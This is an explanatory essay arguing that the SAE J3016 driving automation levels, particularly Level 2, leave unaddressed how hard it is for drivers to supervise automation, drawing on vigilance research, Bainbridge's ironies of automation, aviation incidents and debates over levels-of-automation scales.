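# The criticism that SAE driving automation levels hide the difficulty of human supervision

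## What the SAE levels ask of the person behind the wheel

SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and truck industries, publishes J3016, a standard that sorts driving automation into six levels. They range from Level 0, an ordinary car, to Level 5, a car that can drive itself wherever a competent person could. SAE issued the first edition in January 2014, and people well beyond engineering began using the levels. Canellas and Haga note in *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020) that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, adopted them as its own categories.

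Most of the dispute about J3016 concerns Level 2, which SAE calls partial driving automation. Level 2 systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise, steer the car and control its speed while the driver watches the road and the system and corrects the system's mistakes. Safety engineers and researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) object that the standard assigns this supervision to drivers but does not address whether people can do it.

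The SAE levels are currently defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a 41-page document written jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). SAE largely adopted the levels that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute published in 2013 and added a sixth for full automation. Work on a successor began in August 2023, according to the project page of the German standards body DIN, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. But ISO's edition of the joint text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is still listed as "published", with a note that it is due for revision, and the catalogues list no later edition, so the 2021 wording is the one that criticism should address.

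### The driving task and the six levels

SAE bases its levels on the dynamic driving task, its name for the moment-to-moment work of driving. The task has six parts: steering; accelerating and braking; watching the surroundings; responding to what happens there; planning manoeuvres such as overtaking; and making the car noticeable with lights, horn and signals. It doesn't include choosing a destination or route. Watching includes detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, and preparing to respond. SAE calls watching and responding together "object and event detection and response", and much of the dispute over Level 2 is about who does that part.

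A feature's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its maker designs it to work, which can include types of road, speeds, weather, time of day and the presence of lane markings. SAE levels apply to individual features rather than whole cars, so one car may have a Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway feature and a Level 4 parking feature. The level at any moment is that of whichever feature is on.

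| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Nothing continuous; it may warn, or brake or steer for a moment in an emergency | All the driving |
| 1: Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | The rest of the driving; supervise the system; take over whenever needed |
| 2: Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed together | Watch for hazards and respond to them; supervise the system; decide when it should be on; take over at once when needed |
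| 3: Conditional driving automation | All the driving within its operational design domain; asks the person to take over when it cannot continue | No supervision, but be ready to take over on request or when the car has an evident fault |
| 4: High driving automation | All the driving within its operational design domain, and brings the car to a safe stop by itself if necessary | Nothing while the system is on |
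| 5: Full driving automation | The same, on any road and in any conditions that a typical driver could manage | Nothing while the system is on |

SAE puts its main boundary between Levels 2 and 3. The person is driving at Level 2 and below, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, while the system is driving at Level 3 and above, even if somebody sits in the driver's seat. SAE's public chart, which the education coalition PAVE still distributed as *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), states the person's duty at Level 2: "You must constantly supervise these support features".

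### What Level 2 asks

Behind that line stand four duties, which SAE International assigns to the Level 2 driver "at all times".

The driver performs whatever part of the dynamic driving task the system does not. A Level 2 system can detect and respond to some objects, as it must to follow another car, but SAE describes this ability as limited because there are events the system cannot recognise or cannot respond to. The driver has to handle those events, but the definition does not specify which they are.

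The driver also supervises, which SAE defines as monitoring the feature's performance, responding when it does something inappropriate, and completing the rest of the driving task. Its example is a driver who notices that the cruise control is not keeping its distance from the car ahead in a curve, and brakes. The driver therefore has to watch both the road and the machine, and judge whether the machine is handling the road properly. SAE does not specify how much attention is enough. It notes that drivers of conventional cars look at the road intermittently while they tune a radio or read signs, so monitoring does not require watching the road continuously.

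The stated purpose of intervening changed slightly between editions. In the 2018 text, which Canellas and Haga quote, the driver intervenes as necessary to maintain "safe operation" of the vehicle. SAE dropped "safe" from the 2021 text without giving a reason, though the change fits a document whose drafters wanted to describe roles rather than judge safety. In its public chart, SAE International (2021) still tells drivers to steer, brake or accelerate as needed "to maintain safety".

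The driver must also decide when the system should be on. Level 3 and Level 4 features must check that they are inside their operational design domain and must not operate outside it. SAE International expressly exempts Level 2 features from that rule. A maker may add such a check, but without one the driver has to know the system's design limits and notice when the car is about to cross one.

Finally, the driver must perform the entire driving task "immediately" whenever the situation requires it, even if the system gives no alert. J3016 calls such an alert a request to intervene and reserves the term for Level 3. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, discussed this in a 2021 interview with Brooke and Visnic of SAE's magazine group. She said the driver of a car with Super Cruise must be ready to take over "with or without notice at any time", for instance when something falls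 off the truck ahead. Super Cruise does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong, which she said is why it monitors the driver's face with a camera.

SAE's definition of system failure can also hide the difficulty of supervision. SAE does not count a passing lapse as a failure if it comes from a limit in a Level 2 feature's design and the feature otherwise keeps doing its part. Under that definition, a system that misses a stopped vehicle and keeps steering smoothly towards it may well be working as designed, so it would have no fault to report.

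After a request to intervene, a Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds. Wendling told Brooke and Visnic that handing control to the person in a time-critical situation would make no sense, so the vehicle has to manage such situations itself. At Level 2, the human has to handle the same kind of emergency immediately. This could be reasonable only if the Level 2 driver, unlike the Level 3 one, has actually been watching all along.

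In SAE J3016, a person's "role" is what the design expects of them, whether or not they do it. A driver who ignores the road while the cruise control is on "still has the role of driver". By the same logic, SAE still defines a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep as the user who is ready to take over.

### How a feature gets its level

A set of slides from 2017, now on NHTSA's website, shows how little of this enters into the classification. Levasseur Tellis of Ford presented them for a research consortium of Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Toyota and Volkswagen. Tellis, in *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, gives designers a flow chart of five yes/no questions:

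1. Does the feature perform sustained control of steering or of speed? If not, it is Level 0.
2. Does it control both? If not, Level 1.
3. Does it require supervision by the driver in normal operation? If so, Level 2.
4. Does it rely on the driver to take over when it is not operating normally? If so, Level 3.
5. Is its scope of operation limited? If so, Level 4; if not, Level 5.

The third question is whether the driver must supervise, and a yes ends the procedure. The designer does not have to state how often the driver will need to step in, how many seconds the driver will have to do it, or how many hours the driver must keep watching while nothing happens. This is adequate for classifying features, but a Level 2 label therefore gives no information about how difficult the required supervision is.

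The carmakers in the consortium recognized the difficulty. The same slides advise that a Level 2 interface should not encourage complacency and must not suggest that drivers can stop watching for hazards altogether. Tellis also describes preliminary tests of whether a driver can resume driving when the system cannot manage a hazard, and lists, as a subject for research, how likely drivers are to disregard the principles for Levels 2 and 3. All of this accompanied the levels as design advice, and none of it became a condition for calling a system Level 2.

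The manufacturer supplies the answers to the flow chart. SAE International says levels are "assigned, rather than measured". It argues that no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level, because the level expresses what the designers intend the person and the system each to do. Watching a car drive for an hour without a mistake would not show whether its maker intends the driver to supervise it. By the same reasoning, a prototype feature intended for Level 4 is Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it, ready to intervene. Poor performance by the system or the user does not automatically change the level either.

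This rule is coherent, and it is hard to see how a classification by roles could work otherwise. But it lets the maker alone decide whether the human has a duty to supervise, simply by declaring it. Canellas and Haga single out the rule as one that adds to the driver's uncertainty. The declaration also has legal weight, because in 2020 Level 2 was the highest level that many US states allowed without formal regulation.

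### What SAE disclaims

SAE's response to the complaint that J3016 fails to keep drivers safe is that the document was never meant to do so. The 2021 edition includes a section headed "This document is not a specification and imposes no requirements." J3016 is a taxonomy, a set of agreed names, and SAE International adds that the levels imply no judgement about how well a system performs. The levels are also not a ranking, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2, and a feature's level is not evidence that the feature is unsafe.

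SAE likewise does not require driver monitoring systems, which use sensors and software to estimate whether the driver is paying attention and respond with warnings or other actions if not. It calls such monitoring "primarily useful for Levels 2 and 3" and describes it as a likely countermeasure to misuse, including over-reliance due to complacency. Wendling told Brooke and Visnic that guidance on monitoring belonged to a different SAE committee, and that every Level 2 system then on the road had some form of it, most often a sensor in the steering wheel. She conceded that drivers had found Tesla's version easy to defeat by hanging a weight on the wheel. ISO has since issued a separate specification, *Road vehicles* (2025), on driver readiness and intervention at Level 2.

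Even critics accept part of this defence. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, begins *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021) by granting that J3016 is not a safety standard and is not presented as one. He objects that a car that does only what Level 2 requires is unlikely to be safe, and that it would also need effective driver monitoring.

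The defence is weaker on the question of J3016's intended audience. Wendling told Brooke and Visnic that J3016 is an engineering document not really aimed at the public. But the 2021 edition's guiding principles include usefulness to law, media and public discourse, and the first purpose SAE lists is to clarify the human driver's role. People who write rules or buy cars take the level as a description of what the driver has to do. Critics can fairly ask whether that description is good, even if SAE never promised that following it would prevent crashes.

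### The three complaints

One criticism is that J3016 treats supervision as a simple task left to the driver once the system controls steering, acceleration and braking. Canellas and Haga, who had studied how people work with automation in aviation and military operations, call this leftover allocation, which means automating whatever technology permits and giving the human the rest. They argue that the standard assumes the remaining tasks are complete, coherent and within a person's ability. Decades of experiments on people monitoring machines can help test that assumption about human ability.

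Critics also complain that Level 2 covers very different systems. A feature that keeps a car centred in a motorway lane is Level 2, and so is one that drives almost a whole trip through a city, as long as the driver must supervise it. SAE replies that a full description pairs the level with the operational design domain. From that pairing a buyer can learn where the system works, but not how often the driver will have to intervene. Some suppliers call their more capable systems "Level 2-plus". Wendling rejected that label outright ("There are no in-betweens!"), arguing that either the system performs the complete driving task or the person is still driving.

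Koopman also writes that people supervise automation worse the better it gets. He presents this as well known and offers no data for it in that article, so the claim needs checking against the experiments. If he is right, improving a Level 2 system without reaching Level 3 gives the driver fewer errors to catch but makes the driver less likely to catch each one. Whether crashes become rarer depends on whether the drop in errors outweighs the decline in supervision, and the system stays at Level 2 either way.

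## What research on monitoring machines had found, 1948 to 1997

The research that critics of Level 2 rely on began in the 1940s, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to learn how long airborne radar operators could stay on watch before they began to miss things. Over the next fifty years, researchers extended the work to factories and cockpits and found four separate reasons why a person watching a machine may fail to step in. Attention lapses when little happens. People come to trust a system that has worked well and check it less. They lose track of what the machine and its surroundings are doing, and they get out of practice at the job the machine has taken over. A warning or a training course that helps with one of these problems may not help with another, so it matters which of them a Level 2 driver faces.

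### Watching for rare signals

Mackworth's clock test of 1948 reduced radar watching to a simple task, which Shalev (2022) describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move in a circle over a plain white surface, one step every second, and had to report when it skipped a step. It did so 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between. Noyes, in a short history of the field, identifies the participants as British military personnel.

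After the first half hour, participants missed many more of the skips and did not improve for the rest of the session. Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement. According to Noyes, participants also took longer to report the skips they caught. A half-hour break restored performance completely.

Mackworth also tried to keep people alert through a two-hour session. One group watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting made their performance worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the only message came, after an hour, and urged them to try harder. Another group had a second display that showed an aircraft supposedly entering a danger zone, and Mackworth told them in advance to expect more signals there. This made no difference. It is only one experiment, but it suggests that instructions in an owner's manual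 may do little to keep drivers attentive. Noyes reports that shorter spells of work, feedback and, for a while, amphetamines also helped in Mackworth's experiments.

Researchers are less sure why attention fails. In 1997 Robertson and colleagues proposed that people become "mindless" and withdraw their effort from a dull task. In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (2003), Grier, Warm and colleagues tested this by measuring how much mental work and stress participants felt during two kinds of vigilance task. They concluded that watching takes effort and that people have a limited capacity for it. If they are right, a driver who misses something after forty quiet minutes may have been trying to pay attention the whole time.

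Engineers were warned early that people cannot keep up monitoring for extended periods. Canellas and Haga trace the warning to a 1951 report by Paul Fitts on air navigation and traffic control. The "Fitts list", an approach named after him, assigns people and machines the tasks that each does best. A designer who followed it would give long, uneventful monitoring to the machine, but Canellas and Haga find that Level 2 follows leftover allocation, which leaves people whatever has not been automated and can therefore give them that monitoring.

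Still, a road is much more varied to watch than a pointer, and in 1951 it was unclear how well the clock test's results applied to people in charge of complicated equipment.

### What went wrong in cockpits

Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, a report for NASA, accepted that people are poor monitors but noted that vigilance experiments mostly tested perception, such as whether someone had seen a light. A pilot checking the fuel, by contrast, has to combine speed, distance and rate of consumption to work out whether the aircraft will reach its destination. They listed it as an open question whether this kind of monitoring also gets worse with time on watch.

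In the meantime, the evidence came from accidents. In December 1972 an Eastern Airlines L-1011 was approaching Miami on a clear night when a landing-gear light failed to come on. With the autopilot holding the aircraft at 2,000 feet, the crew turned their attention to the light and had trouble putting its bulb assembly back together. The autopilot disengaged, and the aircraft began descending in a slow spiral. An altitude alert sounded, and a radar operator who had seen the descent made an ambiguous inquiry, but the crew never noticed that they had left their altitude, and the aircraft hit the ground.

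Wiener and Curry complained that autopilots tended to fail "gracefully", so gently that the crew might not notice until the aircraft was badly out of position. After one such disengagement over the Atlantic, a Pan Am Boeing 707 fell 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it.

In two of the incidents Wiener and Curry describe, the pilots noticed the error but were slow to act. In one, the autopilot turned the aircraft the wrong way over a checkpoint. The crew saw the mistake immediately, yet the aircraft turned through more than 45 degrees before the pilot acted. In the other, the autopilot pitched the nose down 500 feet above the ground, and the pilot, fully aware of what was happening, reacted only when the position had become critical. Wiener and Curry warn that these reports are too brief to assign blame, but suggest that a supervisor can lose valuable time between seeing an error and deciding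 that it is now his or her job to correct it. A driver using an SAE Level 2 system has to notice the error and make that decision at once.

Wiener and Curry did not oppose automation. Autopilots had reduced workload and improved safety margins, and collisions with terrain had fallen dramatically since Congress mandated ground proximity warnings in 1974. They treated that warning system as a different kind of automation. An autopilot automates control and leaves the pilot to monitor the computer, while a proximity warning system automates the monitoring of the pilot's flying. A designer can add either without the other. A car qualifies as Level 2 by automating control, and SAE leaves automated monitoring to the manufacturer.

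### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, turned such observations into the argument that critics of Level 2 cite most readily. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from aviation. The paper is under five pages long and reports no experiment of her own. Its argument is persuasive because each step follows from the one before.

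"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and tries to remove him. The designer automates whatever can be specified and leaves the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks are leftovers, not a set chosen because they belong together or because people are good at them. In practice, the operator has to watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong.

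Taking over requires manual skill, which fades when it isn't used. Bainbridge cites studies showing that experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while beginners overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. An experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a beginner. He is also likely to be taking over because something is wrong, when the job requires more skill than usual.

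People also forget knowledge they rarely use, and they learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

Operators lose another kind of knowledge within a single shift. Someone controlling a plant keeps in mind a running picture of its state, including predictions and decisions as well as readings. Bainbridge calls this "working storage". It takes time to build, so manual operators might come to the control room fifteen to thirty minutes early to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over lacks that picture and must act on minimal information. Researchers describe a person in this state as "out of the loop".

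Bainbridge cited Mackworth as showing that even a highly motivated person cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible". The clock test does not support a claim that strong, since Mackworth's participants missed more signals but not all of them, though a large fall in detection is enough for her argument. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A driver could likewise keep a hand on the steering wheel, which a car may treat as evidence of attention, without attending to the road.

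The irony that Bainbridge considered more serious is that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If the computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator cannot verify its decisions as it makes them. He can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and the company may have bought the computer because it did not trust that judgement. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates a related point of Bainbridge's, that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at or what to look for.

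This part of the argument fits cars less well than the rest. A Level 2 system is not generally better at judging hazards than its driver, who can see a stopped lorry and knows how the car should respond. But the driver cannot see whether the system has detected the lorry. The first clear sign that it has not may be the car's failure to brake when it should, and by then the driver has lost some of the time available for stopping.

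### Trust in a system that usually works

Bainbridge mentioned in passing that operators do not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Researchers later called this automation complacency. People who trained pilots already spoke of complacency. Wiener and Curry quote an airline training manager who saw "inactivity or complacency" in good first officers after as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. When these officers returned to an older Boeing 707 to train as captains, the airline doubled their en-route training time.

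In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they described as the first empirical evidence of how automation-induced complacency affects performance. Operators monitored an automated system while doing other tasks, and the system's reliability either stayed constant or varied. After about 20 minutes, operators were substantially worse at detecting failures when reliability was constant. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied.

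Critics of Level 2 usually give that last result less attention than it deserves. It suggests that complacency depends largely on where people direct their attention when several things compete for it. Drivers who only supervised might therefore catch failures well, at least over periods as long as these sessions. But people are tempted to do something else in a car that steers itself, and its maker is aiming for steady performance.

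The experiment relates only indirectly to Koopman's claim that people supervise automation worse as it improves, because it found a difference between steady and varying reliability rather than between high and low reliability. Wiener and Curry had come closer to his claim in 1980. They reasoned that operators of very unreliable equipment expect trouble and become good at handling it, while operators of very reliable equipment have few failures to catch. They thought equipment in between might be the most insidious, since it works well enough for operators to trust it and then fails. They offered this as a plausible guess and called for research on it.

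Several recent failures remind an operator that the system can fail, but real supervisors seldom get such reminders. Molloy and Parasuraman addressed this in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), which examined how vigilance and task complexity affect the detection of one failure. Canellas and Haga cite it for their claim that people are ineffective at watching for conditions that automation cannot handle.

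*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) gave the field the terms misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to miss failures or make biased decisions. How well people monitor automation depends on how much other work they have, how reliable and consistent the automation is, and how conspicuously it displays its state. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. When hazards are rare, even an accurate alarm can be false most of the time it sounds. If one moment in a thousand is dangerous, an alarm that catches every danger but also sounds in 1 percent of the safe moments will give about ten false alarms for each real one, and people will learn to ignore it.

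Their remaining term, abuse, applies to designers and managers. It means automating functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. Abuse is a harsher name for leftover allocation. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote misuse, which makes it harder to blame an over-reliant operator alone for the mistake.

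### Norman's objection: the silent autopilot

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, accepted most of these observations but disagreed about their cause. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989; published by the Royal Society in 1990), he argued that automation handles normal conditions well but gives people too little feedback about what it is doing, so they are unprepared when it reaches its limits.

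In 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot compensated for the pull to one side until it no longer could. The crew then had too little time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. In a second case, an autopilot corrected for the growing imbalance from a fuel leak without alerting the crew. They found the leak because the second officer noticed an odd gauge reading and mentioned it.

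Norman asks the reader to imagine that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. A first officer who had to keep correcting the aircraft would probably have said so, and the captain would have started looking for the reason. The captain gives up the controls in both cases, but the autopilot makes its corrections without alerting the crew.

His third case involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on approach to an airport on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer noticed that they were too low and spoke up. He got no reply, but the captain, who was also president of the airline, rarely replied. United Airlines had earlier run simulations in which captains feigned incapacitation during an approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew member took between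 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise the problem and correct it.

Norman used this case to show that a lack of feedback causes the problem, whether or not a machine is involved. The case also shows that trained professionals with an obvious reason to watch struggle to supervise a colleague who gives no sign of what he is doing. Norman therefore blamed the design of automation rather than automation itself, which is consistent with the critics' point that supervision is difficult. He also conceded that the information was available in the fuel-leak case. The autopilot had turned the control wheel, where any of the three crew members could have seen it, but neither pilot noticed until the second officer had raised the alarm. Useful feedback would have to attract attention without becoming another alarm, and Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide it.

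### What feedback and training could relieve

| What goes wrong | What feedback could do | What training or practice could do |
|---|---|---|
| Lapsed attention | Alarms can watch for known faults; feedback on results improved detection in Mackworth's tests | Probably little; shorter spells and breaks work better |
| Misplaced trust | A conspicuous display of the system's state may prompt checking; false alarms undo the benefit | Possibly some, if people experience failures in practice |
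| Lost awareness | A great deal, if the system reports that it is struggling before it gives up | Little; general knowledge does not include the present situation |
| Lost skill | Little | A great deal, if practice is regular |

Skill loss is the least well-documented danger, although practice, which counters it, is the best-established remedy. Wiener and Curry knew of no accident in which investigators had cited skill loss as a factor, but instructors had noticed it in pilots who used automation heavily. Many crews already switched off the autopilot regularly to stay in practice. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. She added that simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults, so training has to teach general strategies as well as set responses.

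Misplaced trust is harder to correct through training. Wiener and Curry recommended that airlines train, motivate and evaluate operators as monitors, but did not show that this worked. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to make automation fail more often to keep people alert, because operators would then stop trusting the system. She also found it ironic that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the largest investment in training the human.

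All of these remedies work only if the person has some time to respond. Bainbridge wrote that when a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, even an up-to-date mental picture is useless and only a reliable automatic response will work. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process.

### From cockpits to cars

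Norman later applied the argument to cars. In *The Human Side of Automation*, a talk to engineers, Norman (2014) said that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", and that drivers are worse off than pilots in two ways. Pilots train in high-quality simulators, in many cases every six months, while most drivers never train again after passing their test. Pilots also have more time to respond. An airliner in trouble is usually several miles up, which can give the crew minutes, whereas a driver may have one or two seconds, in a car that covers about 90 feet per second at 60 miles per hour.

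So drivers mostly lack the remedies that aviation relies on. A carmaker cannot send its customers to a simulator twice a year, and a car would travel half a mile in the 30 seconds that the quickest of United's pilots needed. Even with much more time, people can fail to catch a malfunction. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew had 24 hours to notice that they were off course, but the ship still ran aground.

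Other differences favour the driver, and critics mention them less often. A driver looks directly at the road, while a plant operator sees the process only through instruments. Often the driver just needs to brake, without diagnosing the problem first. Someone who uses a Level 2 feature only on motorways still drives by hand everywhere else, so their skill should fade more slowly than it did in Bainbridge's control rooms. Norman, though, expected drivers' skill to fade as automation took over more of the driving. Many hazards come into view well before they become urgent, which gives an attentive driver more than two seconds to respond.

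How much this helps depends on whether drivers are still attentive after the car has steered faultlessly for an hour, and on how quickly they act when they see trouble. Studies of radar operators and airline crews could not settle these questions, and it took experiments with drivers to answer them.

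## The dispute over ranking automation by levels, 1978 to 2018

Engineers were ranking automation by numbered levels decades before SAE did so for cars. The practice started with undersea robots. By the time SAE published J3016 in 2014, a US military advisory board and several researchers had argued against levels of any kind. Some of their objections fit J3016 better than others, because SAE ranks something different from what the first scale ranked.

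### From undersea robots to cars

In the 1970s divers were nearing the greatest depth at which they could work safely, and nobody could build a robot that could do an unfamiliar job on the seabed by itself. Engineers turned to machines with cameras and arms that a person operated from a distance with a computer's help. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control such machines to search for, recover and manipulate objects, and how the degree of automation affects that control. Researchers now remember their work mostly for its scale of ten levels of automation. In a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan explained that they had proposed the scale to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

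*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) summarizes the scale. At level 5 the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the action before carrying it out. If a robot arm is about to close on a pipe and the operator has looked away, the arm stays open at level 5 and closes at level 6, though the physical task is the same. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in whether the computer reports what it has done every time, when the human asks, or when it decides to.

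The scales for cars rank systems by how much of the driving they do. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) used five classes, from a car that only the driver controls to full automation. The third class, partial automation, corresponds to SAE's Level 2. In 2013, NHTSA issued its own five levels, numbered 0 to 4, which Norman described the next year in *The Human Side of Automation*. At NHTSA's Level 2, at least two main controls worked together, such as adaptive cruise control and lane centering. At Level 3, the driver could hand over all the safety-critical work in some conditions and would get a "sufficiently comfortable transition time" before taking it back.

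SAE's 2014 levels differed slightly from NHTSA's. NHTSA had counted electronic stability control, which briefly brakes individual wheels in a skid, as Level 1. SAE counted only sustained control, so the same car was Level 0. SAE also had separate levels for a car that drives itself within limits and one that drives itself anywhere, whereas NHTSA had a single top level for a car that could handle an entire trip.

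None of the car scales ranked the exchange between person and computer over each decision, as Sheridan and Verplank had. A Level 2 car makes each steering movement without the driver's approval or time for a veto, and the driver corrects it afterwards. That would put the car at level 7 or higher on the 1978 scale. A car that always shows the driver what it is doing would rank lower on that scale than one that shows nothing, but both are Level 2 under J3016. SAE did specify who watches the surroundings and who takes over when the system cannot continue, which the older scale left out.

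### Objections to a single scale

The bluntest official criticism appeared in the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report to the Pentagon on unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels. The co-chairs of its task force wrote that they had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" and found them of little help to designers. They called the studies "counter-productive" for focusing on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator. The co-chairs also rejected the idea that a vehicle could run at one level for a whole mission, because a mission involves many functions, some of them simultaneous, and designers can divide each one differently between person and computer.

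The task force complained that the military was underusing proven automated capabilities such as take-off and landing. Instead of using levels, it asked designers to state which cognitive functions and responsibilities belong to the human and which to the computer, and to let that division change between phases of a mission.

SAE avoids part of this criticism by assigning levels to features, but Level 2 is still a coarse category. A Level 2 system might detect moving cars reliably and stationary ones poorly. Its level would be the same for both hazards, even though the driver would have to watch much more closely for stationary cars.

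Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, took up the Board's report and added their own objections. They distinguished how well a machine can manage by itself from how much freedom people give it, which a single scale combines. NASA had a large team of engineers closely control its early Mars rovers, which could have done more alone, because a failure would have cost so much. People can also give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify, which Bradshaw and colleagues call over-trust. It is unclear whether a machine with much freedom and little ability belongs above or below another machine on the scale. A Level 2 feature that keeps running outside its design limits would have too much freedom, and J3016 does not forbid this.

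Bradshaw and colleagues also attacked the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over a person's task without changing the rest of the work. They argued that automating part of a job redistributes the work and makes person and machine depend on each other in new ways. A driver who hands over the steering, for example, has the new task of judging how the machine steers. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types*, a later work that draws on the same research, lists some of the skills this takes, including fighting off boredom and fatigue to keep monitoring during routine stretches, and maintaining the manual skill that the automation has made less necessary. A table of who does what has no obvious place for either. Bainbridge had seen both problems in control rooms thirty years before Bradshaw and colleagues wrote.

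Numbered levels also suggest a direction for development. The Defense Science Board, quoted by Bradshaw and colleagues, complained that readers took Sheridan's levels for "scaffolds of increasing difficulty" that a development programme should work through in order. Shneiderman similarly criticises the levels for cars because he thinks they imply that more automation must mean less human control. He would rate automation and human control separately, so that designers could aim for a lot of both. A modern camera, for instance, automates focus and exposure but leaves the photographer in charge of the picture.

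SAE says its levels are not a ranking, and a carmaker can go from Level 2 to Level 4 without ever selling a Level 3 car. Shneiderman's charge also fits Level 2 only loosely, since the driver keeps full authority over the car. But that authority is useful only while the driver is paying attention. Whatever SAE intends, numbering the levels from 0 to 5 encourages people to assume that each improves on the one below, while research on monitoring suggests that the middle levels may be the worst for the human.

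### Norman's alternative: collaboration

Norman's 2014 talk warned of that middle stretch and proposed a way to make it safer. He favored fully automated cars. NHTSA's Levels 0 and 4 did not concern him, because the person drives at Level 0 and is a passenger at Level 4. He objected to Levels 1 to 3. He saw leftover allocation in their definitions, though he did not use that term, and complained that it made people "second-class participants".

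Norman's remedy resembled the Fitts list. He wanted designers to start with what people do well, such as recognising patterns, coping with surprises and setting goals, and to leave precise control and prolonged monitoring to the machine. In his car, the driver would keep deciding where to turn and how fast to go, and the automation would work out how much to steer and brake. The driver would always have something to do and would therefore always know what was happening. The car would also give the feedback he had found missing in autopilots, for which he now had examples: vibration in the steering wheel or seat, and parking beeps that quicken as an obstacle gets closer.

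Norman called this "collaboration, not supervision". He had little evidence that it would work in cars. His main example was a team that had used the approach to run a humanoid robot in a disaster-response competition organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He granted that more research was needed and that many drivers would resist losing final control. Choosing a turn or a speed also keeps a driver busy without ensuring that the driver sees a stopped lorry that the car has failed to detect. If the car monitors the road, as Norman's division of labour implies, it has to do so well enough that nobody needs to check, but a Level 2 system by definition needs a driver to supervise it.

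The critics also disagree about whether machines should be teammates. Bradshaw and colleagues want machines that can work as team players. Shneiderman rejects the idea of computers as teammates or collaborators and wants tools that people control.

### What levels are good for

Levels give people a shared vocabulary. An engineer who says that a feature is Level 2 has told a regulator that the driver is still responsible for watching the road, which brand names like Autopilot do not make clear. This benefit is easily lost when two bodies use different scales. NHTSA and SAE classified stability control differently until NHTSA adopted SAE's scale.

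A scientific defence came from experiments that varied how much a machine did and measured how people performed. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can do more or less at each stage. Wickens and colleagues later combined stage and level into a "degree of automation", which rises when the machine does more at any stage or works at a later one.

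Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey pooled 18 such experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As the degree of automation rose, people performed better in routine operation and their workload fell. But they understood the situation less well and did worse when the automation failed and they had to take over. These harms were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. Wickens named this pattern the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

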